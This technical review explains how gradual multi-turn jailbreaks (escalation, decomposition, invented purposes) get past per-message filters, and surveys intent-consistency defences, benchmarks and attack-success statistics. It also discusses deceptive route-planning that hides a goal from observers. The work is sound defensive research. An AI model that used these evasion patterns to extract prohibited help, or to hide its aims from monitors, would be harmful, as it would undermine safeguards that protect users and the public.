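# Checking whether a user's intention stays consistent across turns, as a defence against gradual jailbreaks

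## Gradual jailbreaks and the limits of judging one message at a time

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text from a great deal of example text, and a chat model is one trained further to answer users' messages. Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons, fraud or abuse. A jailbreak is any way of getting the prohibited help despite that training. Many jailbreaks fit into one message, but a gradual jailbreak spreads the attempt over a series of messages, none of which need look harmful alone.

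One kind of defence against gradual jailbreaks estimates what the user wants at each turn (one user message and the model's reply). It compares these estimates across the conversation, then allows, warns or blocks depending on whether they shift or converge on something harmful. This comparison checks cross-turn intention consistency, which roughly means whether the user still seems to want the same acceptable thing. It takes more computation than screening each message separately, so the case for it depends on how badly separate screening fails.

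### What the model receives and what a filter receives

At each turn the software around a chat model passes it the new message together with the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies and any instructions from the developer. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, write this as

$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

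Here $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, and $H_{t-1}$ is the history up to that point. The model $V$ draws its reply $r_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on both $q_t$ and $H_{t-1}$, and the message and reply then become part of the history. The same message can therefore need quite different answers in different conversations. For example, a request to make the second part more detailed doesn't state its subject, so the model has to find it in the history.

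A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a separate model that classifies messages or replies as safe or unsafe. A company can use one to screen what users send to the chat model, what the chat model sends back, or both. Some guard models return only a label, while others return a risk score, a number for how dangerous a turn or conversation appears. The company then picks the threshold above which it acts.

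Designers can choose how much of a conversation a guard model receives. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish three scopes: the current turn, the full session, and several linked sessions. At the narrowest scope, the guard model receives $q_t$, perhaps with $r_t$, while the chat model receives $q_t$ and all of $H_{t-1}$. The guard model therefore judges the turn on less evidence than the chat model uses to answer.

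### How the harm gets spread out

The most familiar kind of gradual jailbreak is escalation, in which the user starts with requests that the model readily answers, then makes each new request slightly more harmful or more actionable than one it has already accepted. In decomposition, the user splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless separately and combines the answers afterwards, so no message needs to be worse than the one before.

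In other attacks, the user spends the early turns establishing a false purpose, through a role, a project or a protective reason, so that the later request seems to follow from it. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) includes this as "scene construct", one of its seven attack methods. Actual attacks often combine these patterns, and an invented purpose makes escalation easier.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues classify attacks by where the attacker organises the harmful intent, and they find four places:

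- The wording of the queries. Earlier messages shape the context in which the model reads later ones. The three shapes above mostly belong here.
- The changing strategy. The goal stays fixed while the attacker follows or revises a route towards it, using a schedule written in advance, a search guided by feedback, or another language model that plans the next move.
- Branching histories. The attacker explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to decide how to proceed in another.
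- Separate sessions, over which the attacker splits the goal itself.

The categories overlap, so a method can have several labels. Two reviewers labelled the 45 methods independently, agreed on 40, and settled the other five by discussion.

The scheme is useful to a defender because the location of the intent determines how much the defender has to observe. Intent organised through the wording usually becomes clear only from the whole session. According to the systematization's discussion, detecting changing strategies also commonly requires the whole session, but its table of methods lists many of these attacks as observable in a single turn. Both could be right, since an attacker who pursues one fixed goal by new routes may well reveal it in a single message. Branching and splitting put some of the evidence outside any one conversation. A consistency check that reads a single conversation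 might therefore catch intent organised through wording or changing strategies, but it can catch branching and splitting only where enough of the goal shows in that conversation.

### Why every message can pass

Suppose a filter gives each message a score $f(q_t)$ and blocks it when the score reaches a threshold $\theta$. A conversation of $N$ turns gets through untouched whenever

$$\max_{t \le N} f(q_t) < \theta$$

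In the formulation of Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, a judge scores how well the output generated from the accumulated history matches the attacker's goal. The attack succeeds if that score reaches its own threshold at some turn within the limit. The filter scores each message separately, so its scores need not rise when the judge's score does. If six messages each score 0.2 and the filter blocks at 0.5, all six pass, even if the six replies together achieve the attacker's goal. Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.2 would stop this conversation, but it would also block every ordinary message that scores 0.2.

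A more accurate classifier helps only up to a point. Two people can send exactly the same message, one as part of coursework and the other as part of an attack. A classifier that scores only that message must give both the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them, however good its training. The difference between the two cases is in the conversation history.

*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes multi-turn attacks built from harmless-looking questions on subjects related to a harmful one, and reports that the messages got past Llama Guard 2.

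There is more evidence on refusal training, a neighbouring problem. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spend up to 30 minutes each on a harmful request. They attacked four defences built into a version of Llama 3. Against three of the defences, the red teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the rate at which at least one of six automated single-turn attacks succeeded. Against the fourth, Cygnet, they succeeded 70.4% of the time, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks.

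Those red teamers faced no guard model, and they differed from the automated attacks in skill and method as well as in the number of turns they had. The experiment is good evidence that resistance to single-message attacks does not carry over to conversations, but it does not measure how often a filter misses attacks.

Judging messages separately is still useful because some attackers are careless. Li, Han and colleagues recorded plain direct requests among the successful tactics. A per-message filter takes little compute and may catch many of these requests, but patient attackers who build up gradually get past it.

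### How current models fare

The broadest recent comparison is *Proprietary Problems*, from the networking and security company Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which outsiders can query but whose parameters are not public. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn tests comprised 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models, with an attacker who could adapt to the replies. The table gives nine of the 15 models. The single-turn figures for Nova Lite and Nova Micro are calculated from the multi-turn rates and the differences that Conley and Chang report.

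| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
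| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but fails more than twice as often in conversation. Grok's multi-turn failure rate was about 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Cisco adds in a summary of the work that in its earlier test of eight open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), multi-turn failure rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates.

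Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern. They did much better in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn one, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of the whole group. Conley and Chang do not establish a cause, but the choice of prompts may explain it. The single-turn set included prepared manipulations such as impersonation and paraphrase, and Cisco's team had picked prompts partly for their high success rates. A model especially vulnerable to those templates would do badly on single prompts but might still resist attacks spread over a conversation. Because the two tests did not use the same set of requests, the differences between their results do not cleanly measure the effect of extra turns. It is safer to conclude that a single-turn score is a poor guide to a multi-turn score, which may be higher or lower.

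The multi-turn column also covers more than gradual jailbreaks. Conley and Chang analyse five families of strategy, including role-play and reframing refused requests. Incremental escalation, the strategy that consistency checks most obviously address, had the lowest average success rate of the five across all models, but at 20.04% it was still high. Role-play had the highest, 29.89%.

Cisco ran the models without the filters and developer instructions that a finished product normally has. Chang said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. This is plausible, but Cisco sells guardrails and the study did not test any. The results are from May 2026 and give no direct information about later models.

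### Measures

Attack success rate here means the share of attack conversations in which the model delivers harmful content. Cisco's percentages are the share of individual attacks that succeed, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. A conversation with one success in five attempts would score 20% by Cisco's measure and 100% by the one used here, so the share of conversations in which the model delivered harmful content could be considerably higher than the table suggests.

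Recall is the share of harmful conversations that a defence flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Neither is informative without the other, since a defence that flags everything has perfect recall. The false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per turn or per conversation. A check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns will flag about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations if its errors are independent ($1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$). A related fault is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

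High recall doesn't necessarily mean a low attack success rate. If a defence flags a conversation one turn after the chat model has sent the harmful reply, the detection counts fully towards recall even though the attack has already succeeded. A defence can also miss an attack that the chat model then refuses on its own, which lowers recall but does no harm.

### The test sets

Researchers use five public test sets again and again, and "harmful conversation" means different things in them.

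Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) contains the successful jailbreaks from the red-teaming study by Li, Han and colleagues, with 2,912 user messages in 537 conversations. A jailbreak counted as successful only if the red teamer, a human reviewer and then a GPT-4o classifier judged that the model had produced harmful output. The public version omits the models' replies, so anyone who replays the messages against another model is testing attempts that may not succeed. The set also mixes gradual jailbreaks with other tactics, such as disguising harmful words, so a detector's good recall on it is only partial evidence that it catches gradual jailbreaks.

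*SafeMTData* comes from the attack method of Ren and colleagues, and the public copy on Hugging Face has about 2,280 rows. The attacking model drafts the messages while guessing at the target's replies, so a positive example is an attempted jailbreak that may not have succeeded.

SafeDialBench contains 4,053 conversations of three to ten turns in Chinese and English. Human annotators played the user against one of three chat models and could stop once the jailbreak had clearly succeeded or the model had firmly refused, so the positive examples are again attempted jailbreaks, whether or not they succeeded. When Cao and colleagues test a model on the set, evaluators score each reply from 1 to 10, and the conversation's score is the lowest of these.

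CoSafe has 1,400 three-turn conversations. According to Ren and colleagues, it relies on references to earlier turns and places the harmful intent in the last message. Its positive examples are also attempted jailbreaks, and they test whether a defence can work out what a late message refers to more than whether it notices a gradual change of direction.

Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023 to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Each prompt is a single message, so a check for consistent intention across turns has no earlier messages to compare it with.

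For the sets of attempts, another model usually decides which replies were harmful, and the choice of judge can change the result greatly. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran CoSafe against GPT-4.1-mini and got an attack success rate of 1.9% with Llama Guard as the judge and 55.2% with GPT-4o-mini. With their own, larger set of attacks against a small DeepSeek model, the rate was 83.3% with Llama Guard and 73.5%, 43.9% and 26.6% with three other judges. Because Llama Guard gave the lowest figure in the first case and the highest in the second, no fixed correction would make the judges agree. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. On MHJ, with Llama Guard judging, it rose for GPT-4.1-mini from 40.2% with one try to 55.7% with ten. The success rates reported for two defences are comparable only if they come from the same conversations, judge and number of tries.

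## What it means for an intention to be consistent

Kulkarni and Namer (2025), in *Temporal Context Awareness*, proposed to protect chat models by monitoring "cross-turn intention consistency", among other things, but did not define the phrase formally. Their system keeps a running risk score. A language model rates each turn for "intent shifts and other factors", and the system then adds points for four patterns: a change of language, a change of subject area, time sensitivity and prohibited content. None of these patterns involves comparing one intention with another. The language model might compare intentions when it rates a turn, but Kulkarni and Namer don't specify what should count as a shift.

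Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecGuard* that multi-turn defences in general leave their criterion for a violation implicit in trained weights, instructions to a judge model or scoring rules. This matters for intentions because "consistent" has at least three reasonable meanings, and they give different answers even for very simple conversations.

### Three tests

Let $g_1, \dots, g_t$ be the per-turn intents, which are the defence's estimates of what the user wants at each turn. Let $G_t$ be the overall objective, the single goal that best explains the first $t$ turns, and let $S$ be the purpose the user has stated, if there is one. A defence can then run any of these tests:

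- Agreement: each intent is close to the one before it, so $d(g_{i-1}, g_i) \le \delta$ for every $i$ from 2 to $t$. Here $d$ measures how different two intents are, and $\delta$ is the largest difference the defence tolerates.
- Fit with the stated purpose: each intent is something that a person with purpose $S$ would plausibly want, so $f(g_i, S) \ge \phi$ for every $i$, where $f$ measures the fit and $\phi$ is the lowest acceptable value.
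- Direction: the conversation moves towards harm if $h(G_t) - h(G_1) \ge \eta$. Here $h$ measures how much harm would follow if the user achieved the objective, and $\eta$ is the smallest rise that counts.

The direction test uses the overall objective because decomposition can keep every $h(g_i)$ low while the parts add up to something dangerous.

Agreement between neighbouring turns is a weak requirement. If $d$ behaves like an ordinary distance, the first and last intents can be as much as $(t-1)\delta$ apart even if every step passes. With a tolerance of 0.2, ten turns allow a total change of 1.8. Gradual jailbreaks escalate through such small steps, so a defence that compares only neighbouring turns could miss them. Comparing every intent with the first one catches this drift, but it also flags people who have just changed the subject.

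All three tests work on estimates of the user's intention, and the agreement test depends on some of those estimates being wrong. In the formal model of Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, the attacker has a harmful target before the first message and pursues it throughout, so the attacker's real intention never changes. Only the intention that a reader would infer from the messages so far changes. If a defence could identify the real intention, it would find the same harmful intent at every turn, and the conversation would pass the agreement test. The test can detect a planned attack only because the attacker's early messages look innocent.

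### Four conversations about door locks

Suppose four users talk to a chat model about locks. The users in conversations A, B and D begin by saying they have taken up lock-picking as a hobby, so $S$ is the same in all three. The user in C gives no purpose.

| | The user's requests, in outline | Successive intents agree? | They fit the stated purpose? | They move towards harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
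| A | How a door lock works; why some locks are harder to pick; which lock a neighbour, away until Sunday, probably has; how to open that one | Yes, in small steps | Not from the third request on | Yes |
| B | How a door lock works; why some locks are harder to pick; whether the lock on the user's own door is a weak one; which lock to buy instead | Yes, in small steps | Loosely | No |
| C | How to get into a neighbour's flat while she is away; two more questions about the same break-in | Yes | No purpose stated | No, harmful from the start |
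| D | How a door lock works; a recipe for lentil soup | No | No | No |

Inconsistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. Only the users in A and C want something harmful, and C still passes the agreement test because its user never wavers. The user in D wants soup, which is harmless, but D fails both the agreement test and the purpose test.

A and B are harder to tell apart. Both start with general curiosity and narrow, in steps of about the same size, to one particular door, so even a precise measure of the size of the change can't separate them. They differ in whose door it is, and so in what would happen if the user succeeded. A usable detector has to judge where the change leads, and $h$ is meant to capture this. The detector also has to consider the whole conversation, since the last request in A doesn't mention the neighbour.

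C also exposes a weakness in the direction test, which detects no rise because the objective is as harmful at the first turn as at the last. A detector has to look at the level of harm as well, and act when $h(G_t)$ passes some threshold, whether or not it has been rising. Comparisons between turns are still useful, mainly for estimating $G_t$ before judging its harm. After the third request in A, the user could still be a hobbyist, but a hobby gives no reason to mention that the neighbour is away, so burglary becomes a more likely explanation than it was.

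*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work in a similar way. In its "consistency gate", a separate model checks the transcript for gradual escalation, drift from a harmless opening to a restricted objective, contradiction with earlier context, and harmful tasks split across turns. The model can return only "consistent" or "escalating". A harmless change of subject like D's should presumably be labelled consistent, so the gate tests direction, despite its name. It skips the first turn, because a single message cannot escalate, and leaves requests like C's to another gate that assesses what a full answer would let the user do.

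SpecGuard treats persistence as a possible warning sign. Among other things, it tracks whether an objective from earlier in the conversation "remains active", and C's later questions are alarming because C's earlier objective is still active. An active objective doesn't trigger an alarm by itself, because each of SpecGuard's forbidden patterns also requires the chat model to have given substantive help.

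The same division exists in older security research. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2014), in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, distinguish recognising suspicious plans directly from recognising behaviour that departs from the normal pattern. If a conversation's opening sets its normal pattern, D is anomalous but not suspicious, while C is suspicious even though it fits its pattern. People often change their goals in ordinary conversation, so a defence that looked only for anomalies would flag many conversations like D.

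The purpose test has a clear advantage over the agreement test because $S$ stays fixed, so an attacker gains nothing by moving away from it in small steps. But the user chooses $S$, and a false purpose such as writing a crime novel fits almost any question about burglary. Guida and colleagues use a separate gate that treats claims about the user's role or permissions as unverified. It allows an ordinary mention of a job but blocks, for example, a user who poses as the system's developer. The gate checks whether the claim itself is manipulative, so a defence would still have to compare later requests with the claim to see whether they fit.

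### Drift and accumulated risk are different things

Semantic drift, a change in the topic or meaning of messages, is easier to measure than a change of intention, but it is an unreliable substitute. A detector that used drift alone would rank D as more worrying than A, because D has the most drift of the four conversations while A stays on the subject of locks. Drift also misleads when one goal involves many topics, as when someone organising a wedding asks about fonts, nut allergies and train times. Kulkarni and Namer's system flags changes of subject area, which may be useful evidence, but the flag measures drift and doesn't compare intentions.

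Adding up risk is another operation again. Suppose a defence gives turn $i$ a risk score $r_i$ and keeps the total

$$R_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i$$

The total of the turns' risk scores doesn't depend on their order. A conversation that escalates from mild to alarming gets the same total as one with the same scores in reverse. The total also grows with the number of turns, so a locksmithing student who asks ten questions scored at 0.1 each reaches the same total as someone who makes one request scored at 1.0, even if the student's intention is steady and harmless throughout. Some running scores give older turns less weight, which makes the order matter, but they still don't compare the user's intentions at different turns.

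An accumulated score does work better on C, where each message is risky and the intention never changes. The measures detect different things, so a designer might reasonably combine them, but neither a high total nor a large drift proves that the user's intention has changed.

### Goal recognition, the older theory

AI researchers have been inferring people's goals from their behaviour since at least the 1970s, under the names plan recognition and goal recognition. Perrault, Allen and Cohen suggested in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (1978) that a series of acts looks coherent when an observer can see them as contributing to one overall goal. This is close to requiring that a single $G$ explain the conversation.

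Their main example is a clerk at a railway station, who expects passengers to want either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one. A passenger says only, "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" This isn't a complete question, so the clerk has to infer the rest from the two expected goals. A train to Windsor presumably leaves from the clerk's station, so boarding is the better explanation.

Perrault and Allen developed the theory in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980) and tested it with a program that played the clerk. Several of their inference rules can apply to the same remark, and none guarantees a true conclusion, so the program has to rank the possibilities by plausibility. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites a related 1980 paper by Allen and Perrault as an inspiration for having a chat model identify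 the intention behind a query before it answers.

A chat service can't rely on the assumptions that held for the railway clerk. Perrault and colleagues considered only two people who cooperate on one goal and don't change the subject, and they assumed that a sincere speaker wants the hearer to form an accurate picture of the speaker's mind. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) calls goal recognition "intended" when the observed person knows about it and usually cooperates, "keyhole" when the person is unaware of it, and "obstructed" when the person knows about it and deliberately interferes. Most chat users cooperate, like the passenger at the station, but with a careful jailbreaker, recognition is obstructed.

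#### Why one set of actions fits several goals

Lesh and Etzioni (1995) gave a definition of consistency that carries over well to conversations. Leaving aside what the observed person believes, a goal is consistent with the actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ if some plan for that goal begins with exactly those actions and contains no irrelevant ones. The goals still possible after $t$ actions form a set:

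$$K_t = \{\,G : \text{some plan for } G \text{ with no irrelevant actions begins } a_1, \dots, a_t\,\}$$

Their example is a person typing commands into a Unix computer. The person opens a directory of papers, which could be a step towards finding a file or towards checking how much storage the directory uses. Opening the directory doesn't help with finding a free printer, so that goal is ruled out. The person then lists the directory's contents. There are quicker ways to check storage, but people don't always take the quickest way, so both goals remain. Finally, the person searches one paper for a word. This rules out the storage goal, and the person may well be looking for a file that contains the word. Each action can remove goals from $K_t$ but cannot add any.

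After the two requests that A and B share, $K_2$ contains burglary, buying a better lock, plain curiosity and probably a dozen other goals. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) likewise defines the solution to a recognition problem as a set of goals, each with a plan that fits the observations. A defence that reports a single intent at turn 2 has picked one member of the set, and the report alone doesn't show how many others fit the requests as well.

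This definition depends heavily on its ban on irrelevant actions. As Lesh and Etzioni point out, an observer who allows any number of irrelevant actions can't predict the goal, since everything observed so far might be irrelevant. But chat users do ask irrelevant questions. Under a strict ban, the question about soup in D would eliminate every goal that concerns only locks.

Lesh and Etzioni also allow joint goals, such as taking out the trash and fixing the car. This makes D consistent, because the user wants to learn about locks and to make soup. But if a defence can join any number of goals, it can find a $G$ that explains any conversation, so no conversation can fail the check. A defence therefore needs some basis for preferring simple explanations to complicated ones.

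Probability provides one. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, consider a hacker who scans a computer system for weaknesses. The scan is the opening step of plans for theft, for vandalism and for gathering information, and the hacker may have more than one of these goals. Earlier researchers had looked for the smallest set of goals that explained the actions, but this ignores how common the goals are. Bayes' rule takes both into account:

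$$P(G \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \propto P(G)\, P(a_1, \dots, a_t \mid G)$$

The first factor, $P(G)$, is how likely the goal was beforehand, and the second is how likely someone with that goal would be to act in this way. Elaborate joint goals usually have a low $P(G)$, so they are the most probable explanation only when simpler ones fit the user's actions badly.

A burglar is about as likely to open a conversation the way A and B do as anyone else who is interested in locks. If one in 1,000 such users is planning a burglary, the probability that this user is planning one is therefore still about one in 1,000 after two turns. If burglars are 50 times as likely as the others to make the next request, the probability rises to about 5%. A defence that blocked at that point would be wrong about 19 times in 20, but 5% might still justify a more cautious answer if the possible harm were serious enough.

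Geib and Goldman also deal with actions the observer never sees. If a hacker breaks in without a visible scan beforehand, their program infers an unseen one. In one example, the program receives only a break-in and a report of deleted logs, and is allowed to assume up to three hidden actions. It finds nine possible histories and rates theft and vandalism as equally likely goals. Similarly, a chat user might ask only for the last part of a harmful task, perhaps having obtained the rest in another session. The missing earlier steps are a weak clue, because people also bring ordinary knowledge to a chat.

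#### How long a goal can stay hidden

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures how long two goals can remain indistinguishable. It calls an opening sequence of actions non-distinctive if it begins an optimal plan for each of at least two goals. Worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest such sequence. In the paper's airport example, passengers for domestic and international flights can walk the same four steps before they have to turn left or right, so the value is 4. A well-placed barrier reduces it to 0 without lengthening anyone's shortest route.

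The opening of A and B is non-distinctive in much the same way. Unless a consistency check has other information about the two users, it cannot tell them apart at turn 2, just as a message filter cannot tell apart two people who send the same message. A chat service could add its own barrier by asking early on whose lock it is, but a chat user can lie, whereas an airport passenger eventually has to walk to the right gate. Keren and colleagues also assume that people take an optimal route. An attacker can ask any number of harmless questions before the harmful one, so there is no fixed turn by which the goal has to become clear.

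*Deceptive Path-Planning*, by Masters and Sardina, approaches the problem from the deceiver's side. It looks for routes on which an observer is least likely to identify the destination before the traveller gets there. The traveller can "show the false", such as by heading for a decoy, or hide the real destination, such as by staying on ground common to several destinations. In conversation, a user can state a false purpose as a decoy, or ask general questions about locks that would fit several purposes.

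Every route has a last deceptive point, after which the traveller's steps reveal the destination. According to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), deception stops being worthwhile within a certain distance of the goal, and the traveller should then head straight there. In A, the last deceptive point is roughly the second request. This is encouraging for a defender, who can still step in before the model gives any help specific to the neighbour's door.

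The comparison with travel has limits, however. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) points out that classical recognition methods assume near-optimal behaviour and usually treat each encounter separately, but an attacker can return and use what they learned from the last attempt. The observer can also see where a traveller arrives, whereas in decomposition the user reaches the goal out of sight. The last deceptive point may therefore be the final turn, with several goals still possible when the user leaves.

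## Estimating intent by asking a language model to state it

The consistency tests all need an estimate of what the user wants. The railway program chose from a list of goals that its designers had written in advance, but no list would cover everything a chat user might want. Many recent defences instead give a language model part of the conversation and ask it to write down the user's goal. This model, the analyser, can name a goal that nobody anticipated.

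The analyser can estimate the per-turn intent $g_t$ from the newest message alone, but it needs the earlier messages to estimate the overall objective $G_t$. If it is given the whole conversation, its account of the newest turn also depends on the earlier ones. That makes turns harder to compare, because two statements based on nearly the same transcript will tend to agree whether or not the user's intention has changed.

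### Intention Analysis

In January 2024 Zhang and colleagues introduced Intention Analysis, which uses the chat model as its own analyser. It handles one user query at a time and calls the model twice:

$$R_1 = \text{LLM}(P_{sys},\; I_{rec} \oplus P_{usr})$$

$$R_2 = \text{LLM}(P_{sys},\; I_{rec} \oplus P_{usr},\; R_1,\; I_{ct})$$

Here $P_{sys}$ is the developer's standing instructions, $P_{usr}$ is the user's query, and $\oplus$ joins two texts. $I_{rec}$ is an instruction to identify the query's essential intention, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. The model has to begin its reply with a fixed phrase, which makes it more likely to state an intention than to answer the query. In the second call, the model receives this whole exchange and the instruction $I_{ct}$, to answer the query while following its safety rules.

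The method adds the stated intention to the context for $R_2$ and produces no label or score. The model can still either refuse or help.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight chat models on several kinds of single-message jailbreak. For the five models most vulnerable without a defence, the average attack success rate fell from 72.7% to 3.79%. The second call increased the time per query from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary requests that compares a model's answers with reference answers, the win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6% for Llama 3 8B but rose slightly for Vicuna-13B.

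A version that uses less compute gets the intention and the answer from a single call instead of two. On one set of disguised requests, the single call reduced attack success against Vicuna-7B from 73.4% to 5.5%, compared with 0.31% for two calls. With ChatGLM-6B, another small model, the single call reduced attack success only from 45.8% to 39.0%, while two calls reduced it to 6.12%.

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence of this kind estimates intent accurately, because the defence can work fairly well even when its estimates are poor. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the correct intentions with a placeholder or with random tokens. More correct intentions gave better protection, but attack success stayed below 10% even when none of the intentions was correct. They attribute this to the format of the exchange. The repeated reminders about safety probably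 help too.

Accurate estimates of intent don't guarantee safety either. MPT-30B-Chat identified the intention behind nearly every disguised request but still gave harmful replies to up to 19.3% of them.

The attack can also affect the analyser, because it reads the attacker's text together with its own instructions. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) compares Intention Analysis with another intention-based defence on two open models. Intention Analysis did about as well or slightly better overall, but it did poorly on complex jailbreaks, such as those that use role-play or tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The attacker's instructions can override the request to analyse the intention, so that the model doesn't analyse it properly.

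### Inferring intent from the request and then from the reply

Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs’ Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, add an explicit decision. Their method, BIID, asks an analyser $L'$ for an intention and a binary decision $d$, where 1 means refuse. It does this once before the chat model replies and again afterwards. With $q_t$ for the user's message and $r_t$ for the chat model's reply, as before, the two formulas are

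$$(g_t, d_t) = L'(P_{pre}(q_t))$$

$$(g'_t, d'_t) = L'(P_{post}(r_t)), \qquad r_t = V(q_t, H_{t-1})$$

$P_{pre}$ and $P_{post}$ are prompt templates into which the system inserts the message or the reply. In the forward step, the analyser infers the intention from the request, and the system refuses if $d_t = 1$. Otherwise, the chat model writes a reply, and in the backward step the analyser infers what intention could have led to that reply. The backward step is meant for requests whose wording hides their purpose, for example behind a fictional story.

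As written, neither formula gives the analyser the history $H_{t-1}$. Earlier turns can affect the backward step only through the reply. In conversation A, about door locks, the last request asks how to open "that one". An analyser given only this request couldn't tell which lock the user means or whose it is. The reply would contain instructions for opening a type of lock, which would be as useful to a hobbyist as to a burglar. If the implementation follows the formulas exactly, both steps could miss the burglary.

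The formulas may be simplified. Tong and colleagues say that a defence should interpret intent as the conversation progresses, and a prompt template could include earlier turns without the formulas showing it. But even then, the formulas don't compare $g_t$ with the intentions inferred at earlier turns. BIID produces the per-turn intents that a consistency check needs, but it assesses each one separately.

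#### Results

Tong and colleagues replayed a subset of 144 conversations from MHJ, the collection of successful human jailbreaks, against three chat models. GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful. They compared BIID with no defence and with seven other defences. These are the attack success rates:

| Chat model | No defence | Best of the seven others | BIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 57.93% | 14.07% | 1.39% |
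| Qwen3-8B | 53.43% | 19.37% | 0.69% |
| Llama3-70B | 42.74% | 7.91% | 0.00% |

A rate of 1.39% is two conversations in 144, which is a very large reduction. The margin over the other defences is less impressive than it looks, because they were mostly designed for single messages. They include rephrasing the user's message and adding a reminder to behave responsibly.

The other two multi-turn sets are less informative because most of their attacks fail even without a defence. On CoSafe, attack success against Llama3-8B fell from 4.74% to 0.47%. On SafeDialBench, it fell from 15.56% to 1.86%, but the best of the other defences lowered it to 2.63%.

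In all three sets the user's messages are fixed, so the attacker can't change course after a refusal. Tong and colleagues also ran two automated multi-turn attacks. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, while Ren and colleagues' ActorAttack approaches a harmful subject through related ones. On 100 harmful requests with Llama3-8B, BIID reduced Crescendo's success rate from 23% to 2% and ActorAttack's from 47% to 0%.

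The forward step caught most ActorAttack attempts, while the backward step caught most attempts that used a role-play template. Many Crescendo attempts passed both steps, but the chat model's replies to them were harmless. Even without a defence, 77% of Crescendo attempts against this model failed, so the 2% figure doesn't mean the defence has a recall of 98%.

To test whether BIID makes a model less useful, Tong and colleagues compared the defended and undefended versions of Llama3-8B on AlpacaEval. In their plot, BIID keeps a high win rate, while several of the more protective alternatives lose a lot of quality. But AlpacaEval consists of ordinary single requests, so it can't measure how often BIID would interrupt a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject, which is where a check on intentions seems most likely to go wrong.

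### Reading the whole conversation and voting

Conversation history is easy to add to this kind of intent check. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built an analyser that reads the full conversation and decides whether the user is asking for help with malicious activity. They use it both as a baseline and in combination with their own method, which sends attackers responses that falsely look like successful jailbreaks.

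The instructions state that a user may fake a harmless purpose and that harmless requests can contain patterns typical of jailbreaks, so the analyser should judge the underlying intent rather than the surface. The analyser returns a label, "malicious" or "benign", with a short explanation and a topic of fewer than five words. The system refuses requests labelled malicious and lets the others through.

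Because a single answer may be unreliable, the system collects several and chooses an explanation only if it leads by at least two votes. A four-to-one vote would be enough, but after a three-to-two vote the system resubmits the conversation to the model along with the competing explanations. Voting can remove errors that vary between answers, but it can do little about an error the model makes every time, such as accepting a convincing cover story.

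Zhao and colleagues tested the analyser against X-Teaming, in which several language models plan a multi-turn attack and revise it as they go. With GPT-4.1-mini as the chat model, the attack success rate across four sets of harmful requests ranged from 77% to 98% without the analyser and from 60% to 78% with it. In a larger test with 3,817 requests and a different chat model, GPT-OSS-20B, the analyser reduced the rate only from 88.7% to 86.6%.

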